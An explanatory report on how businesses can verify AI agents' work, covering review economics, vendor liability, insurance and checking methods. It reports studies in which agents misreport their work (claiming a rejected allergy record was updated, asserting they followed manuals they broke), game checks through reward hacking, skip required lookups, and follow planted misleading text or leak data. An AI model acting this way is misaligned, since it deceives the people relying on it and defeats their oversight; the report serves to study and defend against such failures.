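Catalini and colleagues expect competition to worsen the problem. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time. The amount of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check therefore grows.

Suppose an employee's time on a case costs $10 and an agent handles the same case for 20 cents. A $2 review adds a fifth to the cost of the employee's work but makes the agent's work eleven times as expensive. If the error rate is the same, the review still saves as much money as it did before, so the agent's low price is no reason to drop it. But a competitor that drops it can charge almost $2 less per case, and customers comparing prices can't see the error rate.

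The evidence that companies respond to this pressure is mixed. In Boomi's survey, 77% of the least-prepared quarter of organisations were moving into production anyway, which Boomi attributes to intense pressure to show a return on their investment. If that 77% is comparable with the 86% for the whole sample, the figure for the other three-quarters was about 89%, so being badly prepared apparently made little difference to whether a company went ahead. However, Boomi has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells help with that preparation, and leaders in another survey said they had slowed down because of errors, which shows that many companies do resist.

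People can skip a check more easily when nobody in particular is accountable for the result. When Asana asked who was responsible for an agent's mistakes, 20% of workers named the person using the agent, 18% the IT department and 9% the agent's creator. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they didn't know. Some 26% of organisations let employees create agents without a manager's approval, and only 9% reviewed the agents employees had made. A bookkeeper who builds an agent to chase late payments may assume that IT has approved the tool, while IT assumes that the finance department checks the letters it sends.

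McKinsey scored organisations from one to four on how well they managed AI responsibly. Those with a clearly accountable owner averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. An owner probably helps, because somebody then has a reason to ask for the error rate. But governance is one of the five things that make up the score, so some of the gap may exist because having an owner itself raises the score. Companies that take responsible AI seriously are also more likely to appoint an owner. An owner whose bonus depends on how many cases the agent closes could easily make things worse.

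### What vendor contracts cover

When an agent goes wrong, the company that bought it often can't recover much from the supplier. According to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a supplier may exclude indirect losses and cap its total liability at an amount based on the fees paid. If a shop pays $12,000 a year for an agent that sends $60,000 to a fraudster, a cap equal to one year's fees would leave the shop with at least $48,000 of the loss. English law limits some of these exclusions, but a business may have to go to court to challenge one.

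*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that such caps push the remaining risk from suppliers to the businesses using their models, and from those businesses to consumers. The shop has a strong reason to check large payments because it will bear the loss. The supplier has less reason to find and fix the fault, although it often knows more about how the agent fails and could fix the fault once for all its customers.

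Xu and colleagues suggest that companies keep a person's signature partly so that somebody remains accountable for an expensive mistake. A signature can serve that purpose even if the person hasn't checked anything. Contracts can have a similar effect. Barnes Law advises stating in the contract whether the supplier provides human review or expects the customer to do it. If the customer is responsible, the supplier can point to a missing review after an error, so the customer has a reason to record a review of every case but much less reason to do those reviews well.

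A supplier's promise to complete specified tests is more useful than a promise that its agent will never make a mistake, which no supplier can honestly make. The buyer can ask for test results on cases like its own. Logs that record the model version, the output and any human intervention help both sides establish what happened.

Catalini and colleagues expect some suppliers to sell guaranteed outcomes and bear the losses themselves. A supplier that had to pay for each wrong refund would have a strong reason to track them, but also a reason to dispute which refunds were wrong, so the buyer would still need its own evidence.

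### Whether insurance encourages checking

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but many companies don't know whether they are covered. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that existing cyber or property policies may cover some losses, such as those from business interruption. But Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that professional errors cover generally requires a wrongful act by the company. If an agent acts on its own and no person did anything wrong, the policy may not pay. Failing to check the agent might count as a wrongful act, in which case the company would be covered.

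Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI-related damage, and American state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to do so, CSIS reports, citing The Information. The most widely available exclusion, written for general liability policies, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury caused by generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. It matters more to a company whose agent writes advertisements than to one whose agent pays bills, because a wrong refund or a misposted invoice doesn't fall into any of those categories. The "absolute" exclusions that some insurers have introduced for professional errors could affect far more office work.

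A few insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy can cover misdirected transactions, inaccurate outputs and agents that act without a required approval.

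By itself, such a policy gives a company less reason to check, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example of $5,000 payments, if the insurer pays everything above the first $200 of each loss, the company's saving from a review falls from $40 to $1.60, less than the $2 cost. The insurer still wants the review because it now bears most of the loss, so it has to make checking a condition of cover or charge more to companies that don't check.

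Some insurers are starting to look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients and for logs and audits of AI output, though not yet in any formal way, according to an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Insurers of AI risks also often run simulations to estimate how often a system makes mistakes. Simulation is a better condition of coverage than human review because it produces an estimate of the error rate, while a company can satisfy a review requirement with an employee who approves everything.

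But CSIS argues that insurers mostly can't see which models their clients use, how they govern them or whether the promised controls exist. It points to cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and, in its view, never developed a proper way to verify clients' security. The paper also says that insurers' requirements largely determined what companies did about cybersecurity. These claims are compatible, because a questionnaire can lead thousands of companies to buy the same security software without showing whether any of them use it well.

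Xu and colleagues compared pricing risk with preventing it. Among simulated customers, a single price for everyone overcharged those with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial users by up to $55,000. Prices based on what each agent did were much more accurate, but didn't prevent any losses on their own. When the researchers used the same information to trigger checks on 1,000 real coding runs, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. They used their own rules to assign dollar losses because no public record of insurance claims for agents exists yet. The result therefore shows that the method can work, but not how much a real company would save.

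Insurance works least well for faults that many companies share. An insurer ordinarily relies on losses averaging out across its clients, but Xu and colleagues show that this fails if a single fault can affect everyone. If such a fault has probability q, the variance of the average loss per client is at least q(1 − q)(S − N)², however many clients the insurer has, where S is the average loss when the fault occurs and N is the average loss when it doesn't. Suppose N is $100, S is $20,000 and q is 1% a year. The expected loss is about $300 per client, but an insurer that charged a million clients $300 each would collect $300 million and owe $20 billion in a year when the fault occurred.

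Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a provider until insurers can manage that risk. A shop's policy could then cover losses when its own agent misreads an invoice, but not when a provider's update makes every customer's agent misread invoices.

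## How an organisation can check an agent, and what each check misses

An organisation can test an agent on past cases, build rules into its software, audit a random sample of its work, have a second model judge it, send doubtful cases to people, or compare its results with records the agent can't change. These methods miss different errors, so an organisation usually needs more than one. They also differ in cost. A software rule checks every case almost for free, while an audit that can show an error rate below 0.1% takes thousands of careful reviews.

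### Tests on past cases

A shop can give the agent 500 of last year's refund requests and compare its decisions with those of the employees who handled them. The shop learns how often the agent and the employees agree on each kind of refund before the agent handles any real money.

The test measures how often the agent agrees with employees, who make mistakes too. Someone can re-examine the cases where the agent and the employee disagree, but if the agent repeats an employee's mistake, the test counts it as correct. Old conversations are also awkward to replay, because if the agent asks a question that the employee didn't, the record contains no answer from the customer.

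Even a long history can contain few examples of a particular decision. The large purchasing log that Pal and Bhattacharya analysed seems to have plenty of examples if each situation is described only by the last recorded step, which gives 42 kinds of situation. They found 668 kinds when they added details such as the type of item, the amount and whether a person or software had acted. About 1.7% of decisions then involved a combination of situation and next step with fewer than 50 examples, and 12.5% involved one with fewer than 1,000. Even 50 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

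### Rules that block forbidden actions

Many tools in the τ-bench airline tests carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the written policy forbids it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78% of agents' failures on these tasks, the conversation looked normal but the final database was wrong.

A fixed rule checks each tool call before the software runs it, and allows or blocks the call. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes rules that catch problems ranging from a missing field to an action the policy never allows, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

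Rules work only if the software has the relevant facts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists two mistakes from the airline tests. One agent refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100, which a simple rule could have blocked. Another charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. A rule based only on booking system data would allow that payment, because the data don't include the customer's budget.

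In other cases the company has the information needed to judge an action, but the agent doesn't have access to it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the recipient's identity and a document's intended use as examples. An agent may send a price list to a familiar email address because it has no information that the recipient now works for a competitor. A rule that checks the staff directory could prevent this, but somebody has to connect the two systems first.

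Actions that are each permitted can also break a policy together. If a payment tool rejects refunds above $200, an agent can still pay the same customer $150 three times. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a failure of the whole workflow in which no single check has failed. An organisation can fix this by having the rule check the customer's total refunds, or by adding a second check at the end of the workflow.

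Stricter rules also stop legitimate work. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) replayed recorded tool calls under five sets of rules, with deliberate faults and misuse added. The strictest set prevented 68% of violations and the loosest prevented none, but the share of tasks completed fell from 36% under the loosest set to 7% under the strictest. A company that counts only blocked violations would choose the strictest set and might not realise that it was also delaying refunds.

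### How many cases to audit

A random audit can find errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. An employee picks finished cases at random, works out the right result from the original documents and compares it with what the agent did. This gives an estimate of the error rate, with a margin of uncertainty that depends on the number of cases checked.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

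p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A company that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the company finds any errors, it needs to check more cases to support the same claim.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
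|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A good agent can easily fail such an audit. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance that 300 cases contain no error is only 22%. The company should therefore budget for a larger sample and decide beforehand how many errors it will accept. If it extends the audit whenever it finds too many errors, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

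The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor finds only 40%, about the share of silent errors that programmers fixed in one experiment, then finding none in 300 cases shows only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 750 cases. Giving the auditor more time and the original order is probably better than adding hundreds of hurried reviews.

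An overall result can hide a high error rate in one category. If gift vouchers make up 2% of refunds, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are correct, the error rate for voucher refunds could still be as high as 39%. A shop that wants the agent to handle vouchers has to sample them separately.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can read every case, which would be too many for a team of auditors. It receives the policy and some record of what the agent did, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Unlike a fixed rule, it can recognise that a customer who writes "go ahead then" has agreed.

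The judge's verdict can depend on how much of the record it sees. Sending a customer's file to a supplier may look harmless until an earlier message shows that the customer had refused permission. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) measures this effect by giving one judge only the final action and another the earlier steps as well. Sharma, Barke and Zorn, in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's complete record against them. Such a tool will probably miss any rule that the company forgot to include in the instructions.

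A judge can also accept a false claim from the agent it is supposed to check. In one case described in *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent claimed that a $200 gift card covered a $192 fare difference. The judge approved the payment, but the airline's software rejected it because the card didn't have enough money on it. The judge should have required the card's balance from the airline's system before approving the payment. In another task the judge was too strict. It required the agent to formally offer insurance again to a customer who had already declined it, and the agent then succeeded in two of four attempts instead of all four.

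Kang and colleagues compared coded rules with a PolicyGuard judge on the 50 airline tasks, using GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. These are the success rates on a single attempt.

| Check | Tasks where the agent should refuse | Tasks where it should make a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 43% |
| Coded rules | 97% | 21% |
| Second model | 100% | 44% |

Both checks made the agent better at refusing requests, but the coded rules halved its success with customers who were entitled to a change. Language models had written those rules from the airline's policy, so some of that drop may come from faulty code. The comparison doesn't show that a judge is safer than a simple rule such as a $200 limit, which a programmer can test in a few minutes.

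A company also has to check its judge. If the judge flags 50 of 1,000 refunds and employees read only those 50, they will find its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. They need to read a random sample of the other 950 too.

### READY and the cost of human review

Sending only uncertain cases to people takes less work than reviewing everything, but the company has to decide how uncertain a case must be before a person reviews it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for setting that threshold. The paper comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), has four main steps.

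1. The company defines the task, collects representative cases and decides what counts as success. It can require particular steps as well as a correct answer.
2. The agent works through the cases alone. The company records whether it succeeded and a signal that would be available in real use, such as the agent's stated confidence.
3. Using some of the cases, the company finds the cheapest oversight policy that meets its target. For example, it might accept answers above a certain confidence and send the rest to a person.
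4. The company fixes that policy and tests it on cases it hasn't used. The agent qualifies only if the lower 95% bound on reliability, and not merely the estimate, reaches the target.

For a confidence threshold, the calculation is:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review.

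Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half the cases to choose each threshold and half to test it. They aimed for 76% reliability and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of the cases they reviewed right. The table gives five of the results.

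| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence values predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimate was just above the target, but it failed because the estimate's lower bound was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked sent everything to a person. It technically qualified, but a company would gain nothing by using it this way.

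This method misses errors that a system makes with high confidence. Even in the half of cases where each system was most confident, the best systems were right only about 84% of the time. An accuracy target of 76% is also low for most business tasks, but with a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. The method could not reach a target above 90%, because the reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time.

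The 90% figure for reviewer accuracy is the weakest part of the results because nobody reviewed the escalated cases. GPT-5.5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 66% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89%. People often miss errors when they start from an agent's answer, so a company should measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on such a margin. The same method can be used for refunds or invoices, but the figures for medical records don't apply to them.

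A company can decide when to escalate without relying on the agent's confidence. Pal and Bhattacharya would escalate a purchasing decision if the company has few similar past cases, if employees in that situation chose many different next steps, or if the amount is large. This can catch an agent that is confident in an unfamiliar case, but it misses mistakes on small, common invoices.

### When a result goes out of date

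A test result applies to the model, instructions, tools and mix of cases used in the test. Suppose a shop audits 300 of its agent's refunds without finding an error, then shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14. A return on day 20 is no longer valid, but the audit can't show whether the agent will apply the new limit, even if the model hasn't changed.

A model update has a similar effect, because the new version may fail cases that the old one always got right, as happened in Toloka's tests. The 300 clean cases then come from an agent that the shop no longer uses. If the supplier can change the model without telling its customers, the shop may not know that its evidence is out of date.

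READY distinguishes between changes that require new runs and those that don't. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate from its saved results. If it changes its definition of success, it can regrade the old runs, provided the records contain the necessary information. If the model, the tools or the kinds of customer change materially, the agent has to redo the cases.

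Most of the labour in a good test is working out the right answers. A shop that keeps its 300 cases and their answers can rerun them on the day of an update and correct only the answers that a new policy affects. It should also audit some new cases, because the old ones can't include this month's products or frauds.

### Records the agent can't change

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it did the work. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long company manuals, found that in nearly every failed run the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the rules, often citing the sections it had broken.

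A better source is a record that the agent can't edit. A shop can compare refunds with the bank statement, deliveries with the carrier's scans, and a "your record is updated" email with the record itself. Software can do this for every case and list the mismatches. The comparison is independent only if the agent didn't supply both sides. If the agent types the delivery date into the warehouse system, that system can't confirm the date.

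Comparing records with each other is good at finding missing payments and false claims of completed work. It misses mistakes that leave the records in agreement, such as kettles filed under office expenses. It also doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason for an action. In one *HANDBOOK.md* task, the agent received an official-looking instruction to process an employee's departure, when the manual required it to wait and escalate. In every run that the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure to colleagues and updated the staff list. The records of those actions would have agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

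### Correct results from skipped checks

An agent can also reach the right result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking time. Some agents cancel without looking it up. If the customer was telling the truth, the final database is correct and the agent gets full marks.

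The IBM researchers used software that turns a written policy into code. Whenever an agent changed a record, they ran the relevant code to see what information the decision required, then searched the agent's earlier steps for a lookup that could have supplied it. If they found none and the final result was still correct, they counted the case as a near-miss.

Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The most common near-miss was moving a passenger to a new flight without first checking that it was available. In other cases, the agent relied on the payment method in the original booking, which might no longer have been valid.

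Skipping these checks seems harmless as long as customers tell the truth. Suppose an agent skips the date check in 10% of cancellations, and 1% of customers give a false date. If these are independent, about one cancellation in 1,000 is wrong, and an audit of 300 final results has a 74% chance of finding no errors. If word then spreads that the airline doesn't check, and 30% of customers give a false date, the error rate rises to 3%, even though the agent and the policy haven't changed. An auditor who checked whether the agent had looked up the date could have found the problem before the errors increased.

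The study used models that are now old and covers only one set of airline rules. The search also needs an accurate detector. On about 400 runs that a researcher had labelled, search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near-miss with no false alarms, but about six in ten alarms from code written by GPT-5.1-Codex were false. A company that wants to search for skipped checks should first test the detector on cases that somebody has read.

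### False claims in the Era benchmark

The final database can also be correct while the agent's message is false. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in companies simulated with Era, a commercial product that imitates business software such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. The agents received 41 requests, three times each, and could try to change any record. The researchers recorded every attempted change but let none take effect, and in most tasks the software notified the agent of this.

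In one task, an employee asks the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that it has done so. The software rejects the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent still told the clinic that the record had been updated. The clinic now believes that the allergy is on file, but a test that checks only the database would find nothing wrong, because the database is as it should be after a rejected change.

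Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, 47% were correct, and 13% broke no rule but didn't do the job. The most common violation was making false claims, which agents did in 290 runs. In 266 runs, the agent followed misleading text researchers had planted in company records, and in 249 it sent sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. When two Slack channels contained false reports that a solved support ticket had been reopened, agents reported it as open in 47 of 57 runs, although Zendesk still listed it as solved.

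The researchers designed each task to tempt or mislead the agent, so the 40% is not an estimate for everyday office work. Refusing so many changes also gave agents more chances than usual to make false claims. The grading depended on judgement. A person read every run the software flagged, and later decisions about borderline cases raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%.

Differences between tasks are more useful to a company choosing an agent than overall violation rates. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had violations in 22% of their runs overall. On refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra had none in 18 runs, while Opus 5.5 had 12. On confidential fields and planted documents, GPT-6 Astra had 12 in 36 runs, while Opus 5.5 had three. A company that tested either agent in one department would have learned little about how it would behave in another.

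A low violation rate can also mean that an agent does very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, at 23%, but it did only 30 of its 122 answered tasks correctly, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. Sadon and colleagues included some legitimate requests that looked suspicious, so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything, and a company can do the same in its own tests.

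### Agents that cheat

An agent may also satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make the books balance could add an unexplained adjustment. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a tracker that measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

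Gray Swan says the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 1,000 similar opportunities a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean eight instances of cheating and 4.1% would mean 41. But the scenarios are designed to test for cheating, and most refunds probably offer less opportunity for it, so a shop can't estimate how often its agent will cheat by multiplying these rates by its number of refunds.

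The figures are still a good reason to prefer some models to others, and to be careful about what an agent can see and change. An agent that can read a test's answers or edit the auditor's log may get a perfect score without doing the task correctly. A company should also avoid using the same measure as both the agent's goal and the only check on its work. If an agent is told to close as many cases as possible, for example, the company should check whether customers got the right result.

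### Widening authority in stages

A company can give an agent a small permission, test the agent, and widen the permission if the results are good. Srikumar and others, writing for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argue that agents need more layers of failure detection as they gain more freedom. The table shows how this could work for one task from each function, using illustrative limits.

| Task | The agent starts by | Test before the next stage | The agent may then | A person still handles |
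|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Proposing an amount, while an employee works it out separately | 300 full-price returns with no wrong amount and no skipped check | Pay refunds of up to $50 on full-price items | Vouchers, larger refunds and disputes |
| Supplier invoices | Matching invoices to orders and deliveries, with no access to payments | 300 real invoices, plus planted duplicates, short deliveries and false bank details | Schedule small payments to known suppliers when all the records match | New suppliers, changed bank details and large payments |
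| Job applications | Summarising applications without ranking them | Recruiters judge a random sample without seeing the agent's view, and the agent judges copies with changed names | Invite applicants to interview | Every rejection |
| Product pages | Drafting text from the supplier's data sheet | An editor traces every claim on 300 pages to its source | Publish pages for simple household goods | Health and safety claims, and anything for print |

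Each new permission needs its own test. An agent's success with $50 refunds is weak evidence that it can handle $500 refunds, which attract more fraud and may follow different rules. The software should enforce the limit at each stage. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but can't send it until someone with the right authority approves it.

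The stages for job applications need particular care, because an agent that fills every interview place has in effect rejected everyone else. Recruiters would have to keep some places for people they choose themselves, and read a random sample of the applications that the agent did not select. For product pages, a company could reasonably move through the stages faster and accept a smaller test, because an editor can correct most mistakes quickly.

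The company should also decide in advance when the agent will lose a permission. A shop might return the agent to the previous stage after any model update, or if a monthly audit finds more than two wrong refunds in 300. Without such a rule, the manager who reported the savings may decide whether three errors are too many.

Some tasks happen too rarely to produce enough evidence for the last stage. A shop that makes 200 payments a year above $5,000 would need 18 months to collect 300 of them, and it will probably have changed its model by then. Reviewing all 200 costs $400 a year at $2 each, so a person may as well keep approving them.
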